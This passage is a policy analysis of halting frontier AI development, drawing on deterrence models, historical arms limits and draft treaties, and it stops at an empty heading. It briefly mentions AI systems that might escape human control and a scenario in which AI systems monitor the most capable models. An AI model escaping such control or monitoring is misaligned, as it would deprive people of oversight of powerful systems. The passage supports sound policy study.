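Only *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) follows a halt month by month. In its main example, the lagging country is six months behind but needs twelve to catch a leader that has stopped, because it has been copying the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. Computing power doubles every six months even while both countries comply, so a secret programme that started a year into the halt would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would need only 5.7. As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors must find violations faster,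 which costs more. After about 19 months, the inspection needed to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from the halt. Halving the cost of inspection delays that point to about month 32, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

Gan calls these inputs illustrative, and the result depends heavily on military value. In the example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5, a race is worth 1, and a successful breakout is worth 3.2. If the breakout were worth 4, with everything else unchanged, Gan's formula would require a response time of 12.5 months. Only 12 months are available on the first day, so the halt could not begin.

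In Gan's model, the fear that leads a government to keep a halt may also stop it from punishing a rival that cheats. Inspection deters cheating only if the country that discovers it would resume training in response. When Gan uses the much higher risks of the scenario behind the model, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the leader prefers keeping to the halt over racing. Its threat to resume is not credible until about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

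### Deterrence by sabotage

A frightened government might punish a cheat by sabotaging its AI programme instead of racing against it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds on this idea in a strategy called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, each great power expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI, so none tries. In the compliance condition, the threat of sabotage lowers D by cutting the lead short, and it works without any government having to trust another's promise.

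Barnett and Scher think the threat of mutual sabotage could slow AI development but doubt that it would be stable. States would have to be able to monitor and damage one another's projects. Security would need to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for a foreign intelligence service to get in. Frontier training is probably large enough to detect and sabotage today, but that could change. They rate the risk of war under such a regime as high. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis looks for the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

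In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller argues that everyone would notice a missile strike on a data centre, but the victim of a cyber attack or an assassination might not know whom to blame. Covert sabotage is therefore hard to deter with threats of retaliation, which makes it attractive to a government that wants to stop a rival. It could equally be used against a country that was complying with a halt. In the same volume, Miles Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed its nuclear deterrent was about to fail.

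This makes the moment when a trigger fires more dangerous, because if a public announcement revealed that one country had the capability, its rival would also learn that time was running out. Sabotage looks more useful as a punishment within a halt, where inspectors can first establish that someone has cheated, than as a replacement for a halt.

### Early and late triggers

Supporters of a halt can reply that when a capability is most valuable, a government also has most to gain by denying it to its rival. This is a good reason to sign and to pay for inspectors, but a weaker reason to comply, because the compliance condition does not include the harm a state suffers when its rival breaks out alone. It does include P, the value of a race in which both sides have the capability. If mutual racing became much worse as the capability matured, say −15 instead of 1, the d needed with a prize of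 21 would fall from 0.9 back to 0.5. The reply therefore holds for capabilities that would leave both countries worse off if both had them, but not for those that mainly harm whichever country lacks them.

Uncertainty about who will lead might also help. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that can win a race by being more capable or by taking fewer precautions. They find that the danger is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. Their formulas can be applied to two teams that each regard the other's victory as being as bad as a disaster, in a race where capability can count for up to twice as much as skipping every precaution. The chance of disaster is then zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if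 both know both.

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot agree to stop. Roussel and colleagues only conjecture that uncertainty about relative strength would make a moratorium more stable, and Sarah Kreps argues that prolonged ambiguity about rivals' progress invites miscalculation. Uncertainty probably makes a halt agreement easier to sign, since neither government knows which of them it will restrain. But the United States and China already have a fair idea who is ahead, and the trigger would remove most of the remaining doubt when it fired, before either had to stop.

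Setting the trigger earlier is a better answer because it lowers the temptation itself. In the illustration above, an early trigger fires when breaking out is worth 5, and compliance needs a d of 0.5 even if nobody fears a disaster. A late trigger fires when breaking out is worth 21, and the same d is enough only if governments put the chance of disaster at about 27%. An early trigger also gives the other side longer to respond, because more work remains between the permitted level and a decisive advantage. When Gan treats the two countries as equal, a halt never starts if a decisive lead takes six months of full-speed progress to build, but it can last about 12 months if the lead takes a year and about 23 months if it takes a year and a half.

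An early trigger requires governments to act on weaker evidence and give up more of the civilian benefits. It may also look like a false alarm, whereas a late trigger may come with a frightening demonstration that persuades sceptics. Some governments that would honour an early trigger might therefore refuse to agree to it.

An early trigger also does not keep the temptation low by itself. If both countries keep adding chips, a secret programme can do the remaining work faster every month. In Gan's main example, the halt ends in month 11 instead of month 19 if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. Limits on new chips would slow this, and a waiting period before withdrawal would give the other side time to prepare if a country left openly, but not if it left secretly.

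## Historical comparison: how military value affected past weapons limits

At The Hague in 1899, governments limited three new technologies before anyone had much experience of them in war. They banned bullets that expand in the body, shells that spread poison gas and, for five years, explosives dropped from balloons. Only the ban on expanding bullets did well. Germany bombed the Belgian city of Liège from an airship within weeks of the start of the First World War, and both sides were using gas by the end of 1915. This record counts against the idea that limits are easiest to keep when governments set them early.

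Police forces prefer expanding bullets because they stop a target more reliably and are less likely to pass through and hit a bystander. But armies could give them up more easily than gas or aircraft, because ordinary bullets were good enough. Gas and aircraft seemed to offer a way past the trenches, and no army had a substitute for them.

### What the comparative studies found

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), the widest of the comparative surveys, covers dozens of attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the cluster bomb treaty of 2008. It argues that how much governments want a limit depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its "horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, civilian deaths, and the risk that the weapon will set off a war or an arms race. It also argues that a limit is more workable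 if the line between forbidden and allowed is clear, armed forces are able to obey it, each side can see what the other is doing, and only a few countries have to agree.

Scharre and Lamberth give military value the most weight in explaining past weapons limits, but they reject the idea that governments only ban useless weapons. Most states have given up poison gas, even though the mere threat of it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, which slows them down and spoils their aim. Legal form made almost no difference, since states broke binding treaties and kept informal understandings. Fear that an enemy would respond in kind was usually what held them back. Scharre and Lamberth based these judgements on their reading of the histories, without a scoring rule, so another reader could class some of the outcomes differently.

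In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, Watts (2015) draws six traits from the legal history of 13 kinds of weapon, and effectiveness also comes first among them. A weapon can be effective because it can win a war outright or because it gives access to an enemy whom little else can reach. Burning fuel, for example, gets into bunkers, and governments have kept the right to use it on soldiers despite the injuries it causes. A model that could break into closed networks would give similar access, so a cyber trigger would probably meet strong resistance. Watts also finds that dominant states often try to outlaw weapons that threaten their dominance but almost always fail.

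Unlike the two surveys, *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* (Lippert 2024) scores its cases, which are 22 agreements made since the First World War. Each agreement gets a score between 0 and 1 for success and for each of four conditions: rivalry between great powers, limits on a country's total forces, demilitarised areas, and delegation, in which the parties have an outside body run the agreement. Software then searches for combinations of conditions that go with success or failure. Thirteen agreements fully succeeded, five partly succeeded and four failed.

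In Lippert's data, limits on total forces between rival great powers tended to fail when no outside body ran them and no area was demilitarised. The London naval treaties of the 1930s and the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935 score zero. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles had the same combination but scores 0.6, so such agreements do not always fail. A halt would also put national limits on rival great powers. The only precedents in the data for adding a strong international agency to such limits between great powers are agreements that the victors imposed after the two world wars. Military value is not one of the study's four conditions, so the study cannot measure its effect.

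The stronger side in an arms control agreement seldom gives up relative strength. It did so in only seven of the 29 agreements examined in Lippert's 2025 dissertation, *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*. The dissertation's theory is that stronger states make this concession when they are short of resources and also see either the wider world as calm or the military balance as dangerous. The theory gets 23 of the 29 cases right, only one more than always predicting that the stronger side will give up no relative strength, so it adds little to the bare count. The low count is a bad sign for the idea of letting China train up to the American level before a halt, because the United States would have to give up relative strength.

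Dodge (2026) reaches a harsher verdict in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, a study of a century of American practice based on official reports, congressional hearings, diplomatic histories and interviews. She argues that the United States keeps its treaties to the letter, while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient and use them to hold back American programmes. One of her examples is the growth of the Soviet nuclear arsenal after the agreements of 1972. This example is weaker than it looks, because those agreements froze the number of missile launchers but let each side put more warheads on each missile, which the United States was already doing. Both governments shifted their effort to what the agreements did not limit.

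Dodge chooses cases to illustrate mistaken beliefs and does not count the treaties that adversaries kept, so her study cannot show how often adversaries cheat. Her argument that arms control tends to follow better relations rather than produce them is better supported. In Lippert's tally, governments signed 29 of 37 European agreements in periods he rates as optimistic, though many of these were peace treaties with defeated countries.

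### Ten limits compared

The table lists ten modern limits. The military value ratings are based on what governments could have known when they signed, because later wars proved several of their judgements wrong.

| Limit | Military value at signing | Telling forbidden from allowed | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing from balloons (1899) | Unknown | Easy | None | Expired after five years; several major powers did not ratify its renewal in 1907 |
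| Gas shells (1899) | Unknown; untried in battle | Easy for shells, but other ways of releasing gas were outside the text | None | Collapsed in the First World War |
| Use of gas (1925) | Modest; armies had masks | Easy | None; victims would know | Largely held on the battlefield in the Second World War |
| Battleships (1922) | High | Easy; ships are large and countable | None formal; each side watched the others' shipyards | Lasted 14 years, until Japan left |
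| Submarine attacks on merchant ships (1930, 1936) | High | Hard; depends on conduct at sea | None | Collapsed within weeks of war in 1939 |
| Biological weapons (1972) | Low in American eyes, higher in Soviet ones | Hard; the same laboratories can make vaccines | None; complaints go to the UN Security Council | Most states complied; the Soviet Union cheated in secret |
| Missile defences (1972) | Doubtful then, very high if they worked | Fairly easy; radars and launchers are large | Satellites | Lasted 30 years, until the United States left |
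| Medium-range missiles (1987) | High, but both sides had substitutes | Fairly easy; the ban covered a whole class | Inspectors on site | Lasted three decades; ended after Russian violations |
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Modest; lasers that dazzle stayed legal | Moderate; depends on what the laser is designed to do | None | Has held |
| Landmines (1997) | Low for most signatories; the largest military powers refused | Moderate; mines aimed at vehicles stayed legal | Reports on destroyed stocks | Most members have stayed; five left in 2025 and 2026 |

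A few powers accepted limits on weapons of high military value, capping their battleships and missile defences and scrapping a whole class of missile. But when the rules governed how forces could use a high-value weapon, as with submarines, states broke them once war began.

### Submarine rules that captains could not follow

By custom, a warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop and search a merchant ship and see the crew to safety before sinking it. A surface warship could follow this rule at little risk, but a submarine depended on surprise, was easy to ram or shoot once it surfaced, and had no room for a captured crew.

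In the first months of the First World War, German submarines mostly kept to the custom of warning merchant ships before attacking them. Britain had begun arming its merchant ships in 1913, and it assured Parliament and the United States that the guns were only for defence. It instructed captains to fire on a submarine that was plainly chasing them, even if the submarine had not attacked. In February 1915, under a British blockade, Germany declared that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed, but Britain refused.

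After a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* in May 1915, killing more than 1,000 people, American protests led Germany to restrict its submarine attacks somewhat. Germany abandoned those restrictions in January 1917, hoping to break the stalemate in the war. The United States declared war on Germany in April.

At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, after the First World War, Britain proposed abolishing submarines. France and others wanted to keep them and argued that the problem was how navies had used them. The London agreements of 1930 and 1936 therefore allowed submarines but required them to obey the existing rules for attacking merchant ships. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to comply. Britain again armed its merchant ships, and by then even an unarmed one could radio a submarine's position to British warships. Within weeks Germany allowed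 attacks without warning on several kinds of merchant ship. The United States, which had strongly protested Germany's submarine attacks in 1915, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

The rules forbade the use that made submarines worth having against Britain, which depended on imports. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban might have worked better, since a navy without submarines cannot misuse them. They may be right, but France's refusal suggests that the same military value made a complete ban unachievable. An AI agreement would have a similar weakness if it let armed forces keep a model that finds software flaws on the condition that they used it only to repair their own systems.

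Bomber crews could also break limits on bombing by mistake. At first, Germany and Britain each tried to bomb only military targets in the other's country. On 24 August 1940, German crews who had lost their way hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and both sides soon attacked cities deliberately. Yet neither used its large stocks of gas on the other. Leaders could keep gas under central control, and any use of it would have been an unmistakable decision to escalate. Both sides also expected retaliation and little military gain. Restraint was weaker where leaders did not fear retaliation. Japan used gas against China, which had no gas of its own.

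### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969. His government had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, doubted that germs were reliable enough for the battlefield, and did not want to encourage a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. Scharre and Lamberth note that the Soviet Union was building its second generation of biological weapons even as it joined the treaty. In the early 1970s it set up a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, whose institutes did medical work alongside weapons research. Soviet scientists had persuaded the leadership that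 the new field of genetic engineering could produce far better weapons than the ones the United States had given up.

In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme, which had by then employed tens of thousands of people.

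The United States and the Soviet Union had signed the treaty with different estimates of what they would give up by complying. Genetic engineering then widened the difference by raising the value of the forbidden work just as the treaty was taking effect. Without inspections, the United States could not convincingly prove that it had stopped, which made it easier for Soviet officials to believe that both sides were cheating.

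The programme gained the Soviet Union very little. A government cannot deter anyone with a weapon whose existence it denies, and nuclear weapons continued to determine the balance of power. So a state may cheat on a large scale for years because its specialists promise an advantage, even if the advantage never comes. An AI laboratory that told its government a decisive lead was a year away could likewise lead it to cheat on a halt agreement.

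### Limits on missile defences and medium-range missiles

A defence that reliably shot down nuclear missiles would be among the most valuable weapons a state could own, because the state could attack without fearing retaliation. Each superpower therefore feared the other's defences. In 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and in 1974 they cut this to one site each. They gave up less than the potential value of such a defence suggests, because an attacker could overwhelm the defences of the time by adding warheads. The United States closed its only site in 1976, within months of finishing it, although the treaty allowed it to keep the site open.

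Each side checked the other by satellite, which worked because the necessary radars were the size of large buildings and took years to build. In 1983, American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not permit it. Because construction was slow and visible, the United States could dispute the violation without assuming that it had already lost the race. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down. The biological programme had run for nearly two decades without such a discovery.

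The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited deployment and some kinds of testing but allowed laboratory research, although Dodge describes it as a ban on American missile defence research. Both sides could therefore keep learning what a better defence might do. The United States gave notice in 2001 that it would leave, citing the danger of long-range missiles from North Korea and Iran, two countries the treaty did not bind.

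The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went further and abolished a class of weapon that both sides had recently deployed at great expense. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads, so inspectors didn't have to determine what was inside. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. These missiles left little time for warning, so each government stood to gain from removing those aimed at its own side. Both also kept missiles on ships and aircraft that could hit many of the same targets.

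Russia began to complain in 2007 that the treaty did not bind China, and American strategists later raised the same concern. Russia also tested missiles that the treaty banned. The United States formally accused Russia of a violation in 2014 and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

Both treaties lasted for decades because only two countries had to agree, and both weakened as other countries acquired missiles. The United States and China lead in AI, but the ability to build a powerful model may spread much faster than the ability to build a long-range missile, especially if companies publish their models. The two countries might therefore have to bring others into a halt within a few years. Substitutes would also be harder to find, because an air force can replace a ground-launched missile with one of its own, but a model that can do AI research has no obvious replacement.

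### Withdrawals from the landmine treaty and the end of New START

By 2022, 164 countries had joined the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines and had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. The United States, Russia and China had not joined. Many members had seen mines as a relic of the Cold War. Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022 that these countries may have felt they were "giving up weapons that they weren't using anyway", and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine might change their minds.

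Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus. A Russian invasion had come to seem more likely since 1997, and Russia was free to use mines itself, though mines had not improved much. Ukraine could not leave, because the treaty does not let a country withdraw in the middle of a war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending its obligations instead, which the treaty does not provide for.

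The five countries left openly, with six months' notice. This was better than secret cheating because other members had time to react. With AI, however, six months is roughly America's whole lead over China, so a notice period of that length would give little protection unless the agreement also kept the departing country from preparing during it.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, ended on 5 February 2026. It took effect in 2011 and gave each side until February 2018 to come down to 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used. In August 2026, Dodge still considered the question of a successor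 open. Between 2010 and 2026, the relationship between the two governments changed, as did the size of China's arsenal, which New START did not limit, but nuclear warheads did not become more useful.

### Escalator clauses in the London naval treaties

A country that felt newly threatened could only stay in the landmine treaty or leave it. The naval treaties of the 1930s also had an escalator clause, which let the parties raise their limits if a country outside the treaty threatened the balance.

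The Washington treaty of 1922 fixed the battleship fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. In 1930 the first three agreed in London to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines as well, but France and Italy would not join that part. Britain worried that its European neighbours would build more ships while the treaty restricted its own fleet. Article 21 therefore allowed a party to exceed its tonnage if, in its own opinion, construction by an outside power had "materially affected" its security. That party had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep old destroyers that it would otherwise have scrapped.

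Japan walked out of the next round of talks. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty in 1936 that limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if Japan did not accept it by April 1937, and Japan did not. In 1938, after Japan refused to say what it was building, the three parties invoked another clause and raised the size limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was building the *Yamato*, a ship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns.

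These terms loosened limits in response to an event, whereas a halt trigger tightens them. They could still be useful in a halt agreement. If a country outside the agreement trained a model above the permitted level, the parties could raise their own ceiling by a stated amount and keep the rest of the agreement, including its inspections. A government that feared falling behind a third country would have one less reason to refuse to join.

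The naval record also shows where this would go wrong. The parties chose 45,000 tons without knowing the size of the ship they were responding to. The mistake was tolerable because a battleship took years to build and aircraft soon mattered more. An AI programme that stayed hidden for a year might be too far ahead to match. Article 21 also let each government decide for itself whether its case qualified, which in a halt would tempt a party to exaggerate an outsider's progress.

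An escalator clause, which lets parties match a rival that exceeds the limits, suits limits on AI tools for cyber attack or planning better than limits on systems that might escape human control. Matching a rival's battleship restores the balance, but building a second uncontrollable model adds to the danger that the halt was meant to prevent.

### Does low value explain what governments ban?

Several lasting bans cover weapons of limited military value. Watts suggests that the bans on poison gas, biological weapons and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect may owe as much to the weapons' relative ineffectiveness as to the suffering they cause. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, yet the states that have them have refused to give them up.

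But the ratings of military value come partly from hindsight. In 1915 gas looked as though it might end the war. By 1918 armies had masks and had learned that gas, which caused less than 1% of the war's deaths, rarely decided a battle. The 1899 ban came before this experience and the 1925 ban after it. Low value can also result from a ban, since armies that give up a weapon early do not spend decades improving it or learn how useful it could have become.

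A weapon's military value also depends on the threats a country faces. Japan's rulers brought gunmaking under state control in 1607 and let firearms dwindle for some 250 years, although Japanese armies had used them by the tens of thousands. Guns still worked, but the country was at peace internally and had no strong neighbour, so its rulers had little need for them. Japan rearmed quickly once American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s. The withdrawals from the landmine treaty follow the same pattern over a much shorter time.

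States may also reject a ban on a weapon they expect to have little military value. When Russia proposed outlawing submarines in 1899, many delegates thought they would be useful only for defending coasts. The conference still rejected the proposal. Smaller naval powers saw submarines as a cheap means of protection, and nobody knew how the weapon would develop.

The surveys probably understate the importance of military value because they include only limits that somebody tried to impose. Governments may never propose limits on the weapons they value most, and the surveys would not count those cases as failures.

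Few of the cases concern technology that did not yet exist as a weapon, and the successes among them are narrow. When governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, the US Army reportedly had at least ten laser systems in development, but most were meant to disable sensors. The ban covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies kept nearly everything they wanted. The 1899 gas ban was also narrow, which left room for evasion. It covered only projectiles, so when Germany released chlorine from 5,730 cylinders at Ypres in April 1915, it claimed to have broken no rule. A halt triggered by a score on one particular test would invite similar evasion. For new technologies, Scharre and Lamberth advise governments to define the purpose they want to forbid and avoid technical details that may soon change.

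They also find that complete bans usually outlast rules on use. A comment in the Yale Law Journal, *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, instead draws on the 1996 landmine rules to argue that regulation is more likely than a ban to get the United States, China and Russia to comply. The two findings are compatible, since the major military powers refused the landmine ban but accepted rules on where and how to lay mines, and those rules did little to protect civilians. The United States and China might likewise accept an AI halt limited to a few dangerous uses, but that halt might then fail under pressure.

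In *Autonomous weapons*, Watts (2016) applied his traits to weapons that select their own targets. He expected states to resist a specific ban, chiefly because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. His earlier study found that states accept limits more readily before a weapon is in wide use. On that evidence, a cyber trigger is already late, since the models that governments tested in 2026 could carry out much of a network break-in unaided. Automated AI research may offer a better chance, but only while governments are unsure of its value and have not built programmes around it.

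## Legal texts: whether military programmes are covered or exempt

Past weapons limits applied to armed forces, because armed forces had the weapons. The first international rules on AI mostly leave them out.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for companies that sell or use AI in Europe. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems that are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). The exemption applies whatever type of entity does the work, so it covers private contractors as well as ministries. ECNL (2022), a European civil liberties law group, had found an earlier draft unclear about companies that build military AI on their own initiative, before any government orders it. The final wording exempts them too.

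The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. A company that sells the same system to an army and to hospitals must meet the Act's requirements, although the Act does not restrict how the army uses it. If the police later use a purely military system, the Act applies to it from then on. The exemption mentions only AI systems, meaning finished products, but the Act also regulates general-purpose models, so lawyers could dispute whether a model supplied only to a defence ministry is exempt. The dispute hardly matters for a halt, because the Act does not ban anyone from training a model, whatever its size.

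artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* gives the official reasons. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law already governs the use of lethal force. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a legal critique, objects that the exemption contradicts earlier rulings of the EU's own court. In 2020 the court held that a government could not escape EU privacy law merely by citing national security when it made telephone companies keep their customers' data. The critique also doubts that officials can separate national security, which is exempt, from public security, which is not. A tool that searches messages for bomb plots serves both.

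The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3(4) excludes national defence, so the convention places no obligations on armies. Under Article 3(2), a country need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, including those of spy agencies, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not give anyone the job of checking that they do.

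In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to report each year on AI's risks and benefits, and limited its work to the non-military domain. The panel can assess whether a commercial model finds software flaws, but not how an army would use it. No text explains whether the panel's mandate covers a model with both civilian and military uses. If governments wanted a neutral body to judge whether a capability that would trigger a halt had appeared, this panel would be an obvious candidate, but it could not examine a military model.

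The EU and Council of Europe exemptions are weak evidence of military resistance, because neither body was free to regulate armies. The EU has little power over national security, and the Council of Europe's 1949 statute excludes defence. The UN scientific panel is better evidence, because the General Assembly can discuss military AI, and does so in its disarmament committee, but its members excluded the subject from the panel's work. However, no one had offered those members limits on their rivals' military programmes in return for including it.

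### How arms treaties handle military use

Arms treaties have dealt with legitimate military work in at least four ways, and the nuclear inspection system is the most permissive. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that countries that have given up nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material, and international inspectors measure it and monitor the sites. But these countries have given up only nuclear explosives, so they can still legally use reactors to power military submarines, and navies do not want foreign inspectors aboard.

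Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the model inspection agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), therefore lets a country withdraw material from inspection.

1. The country tells the IAEA about the activity. It confirms that it has not promised to keep this material for peaceful use, and that it will not make explosives with it.
2. The two agree on the period or circumstances in which inspection will stop. The IAEA keeps track of how much material is outside inspection and what it consists of.
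3. The IAEA neither approves the military activity nor learns its secrets.
4. Inspection starts again when the material returns to peaceful use.

For half a century no country used this provision. Canada planned nuclear submarines in 1987 and dropped them two years later. Brazil, which is building one, opened talks with the IAEA in 2022. The main dispute began in 2021, when Australia announced it would acquire nuclear submarines with American and British help. Their reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. China argued that all the IAEA's members should settle the terms, while Australia and its partners considered it a matter for Australia, the IAEA and its board. Australia promised not to enrich or reprocess uranium and to take the reactors as welded units, which nobody could open without disabling the submarine. The remaining objection is that this sets a precedent, and a less trusted country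 could use the same paragraph to keep bomb material away from inspectors. Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it intended to build nuclear-powered ships.

A similar provision for AI chips would give inspectors much less information. Inspectors can measure uranium when it is returned and find out whether any is missing. But a chip used for a year to train a forbidden model looks the same as one left idle, and the model itself fits on a few disks.

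Under the Biological Weapons Convention, whether work on germs and toxins is allowed depends on its purpose. Article I forbids types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so an army may grow anthrax to test a vaccine. The article's separate ban on weapons and delivery devices has no protective exception. In 2001 The New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. American officials called the work defensive, but critics replied that the treaty bans the device whatever its builder intends. The treaty has no inspectors, so each government judges its own purposes, as the Soviet Union did while it violated the treaty. The United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose its biodefence secrets.

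The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also permits or bans activities according to their purpose, but adds quantity limits and inspections. It allows research on protection against chemical attack, and military uses that do not depend on a chemical's poisonous effect, such as rocket fuel. A country may hold no more than one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals in total, which is enough to test gas masks but too little to fight with. It must make nearly all of this at a single small plant that inspectors visit.

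Most of the argument has been about another permitted purpose, law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The convention's members did not decide until 2021, over Russian opposition, that spraying such drugs is not law enforcement. An AI agreement could not wait 19 years to settle what one of its terms covers.

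Treaties that directly bind armed forces avoid arguments about purpose. The 1987 missile treaty banned the missiles it covered, whatever their intended use. This is simple when an object has only a military use, but it was harder for nuclear tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground weapons tests at 150 kilotons but left out peaceful explosions, which engineers hoped would dig canals and release gas. A country could also learn about bombs from an explosion that digs a canal, so in 1976 the two countries signed a second treaty that put the same limit on each peaceful explosion. Large AI training runs pose the same problem, and one limit for every purpose is the most natural answer.

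### What the draft halts cover

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is another version of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website. Article IV covers state laboratories, because each government promises not to carry out training runs above the limit itself and not to permit them by anyone in its jurisdiction. The draft contains no military exemption, and the United States and China could each veto any special permission, including one sought by the other.

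Intelligence services are very unlikely to accept the draft's rules on classified work. The draft counts adjusting an existing model as training. If the US National Security Agency wanted to adjust a model on intercepted Chinese messages using more than 10^22 operations, it would have to report the run, let international staff see the messages under supervision, and wait for written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector in the building. Above 10^23 operations, it could not do the work at all. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, a common type for AI work, can perform 10^22 operations in about a week.

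Scher and colleagues are more lenient towards data centres that do no training. Their draft requires every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept at a declared, monitored site, including chips that belong to armies and spy agencies. But Article VII allows sensitive sites to have more automated monitoring and fewer visits from foreigners. If the remaining checks cannot show that the chips are not doing forbidden work, the chips must be switched off. Scher and colleagues acknowledge in the draft's commentary that other countries may resent the lighter treatment.

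Military systems already in service, such as those used for targeting or planning, could keep running, because the draft restricts new training and research but allows the use of existing models. Their owners could make only small updates to the models inside them, though.

The versions of the agreement differ on who inspects. In Scher and colleagues' text, American and Chinese auditors would be stationed in laboratories whose work is hard to distinguish from forbidden research. *If Anyone Builds It* gives that job to an international agency. A defence laboratory might find the agency's inspectors easier to admit than auditors from its country's main rival.

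Inspecting a suspected secret site is harder. A surprise inspection needs the agreement of both the United States and China, so either can block one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council vote to stop it, but no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Scher and colleagues rely more on satellites, spies and whistleblowers. They also expect chip sales records to help, since even a classified programme probably bought its chips through traceable channels.

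*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, goes further towards mutual inspection. As one of its contributors describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China move almost all AI chips into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can enter. Companies keep training models there, under a ceiling that both countries raise together. The plan assumes that each side might hide 1.5% of its chips and use them to train the most dangerous military AI it can. Such a programme counts as cheating, and the planners estimate that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. However, *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and still have substantial uncertainty.

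In the later years of Plan A, AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the most capable models do. No general staff would draw up a war plan under such supervision. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the scenario explains in detail how to make computing visible to governments but not how they would reach decisions. For military work, for example, the two governments would have to decide which classified uses to allow and who would judge disputed ones.

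### The case for an exemption

A government may refuse to sign an agreement unless military programmes are exempt. A defence ministry that expects to lose a valuable programme can persuade its government to reject the whole agreement, but it has little reason to object if it keeps the programme. Exemption also removes the hardest inspection problem, because no state has to let a rival's officials near intercepted messages or war plans.

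A halt that exempts military programmes could still slow AI at first. Companies do most frontier training, and government agencies are not ready to take over. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that American spy agencies were short of Nvidia's most advanced chips. If companies stopped training and each government had only its own small stock of chips, frontier AI would advance more slowly.

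If armed forces are going to continue their programmes whatever the treaty requires, it is better that they declare them than hide them. Under Paragraph 14, the IAEA at least learns how much uranium is outside inspection. If a treaty banned everything and both sides broke it, each might know less about the other's programmes.

### The case against

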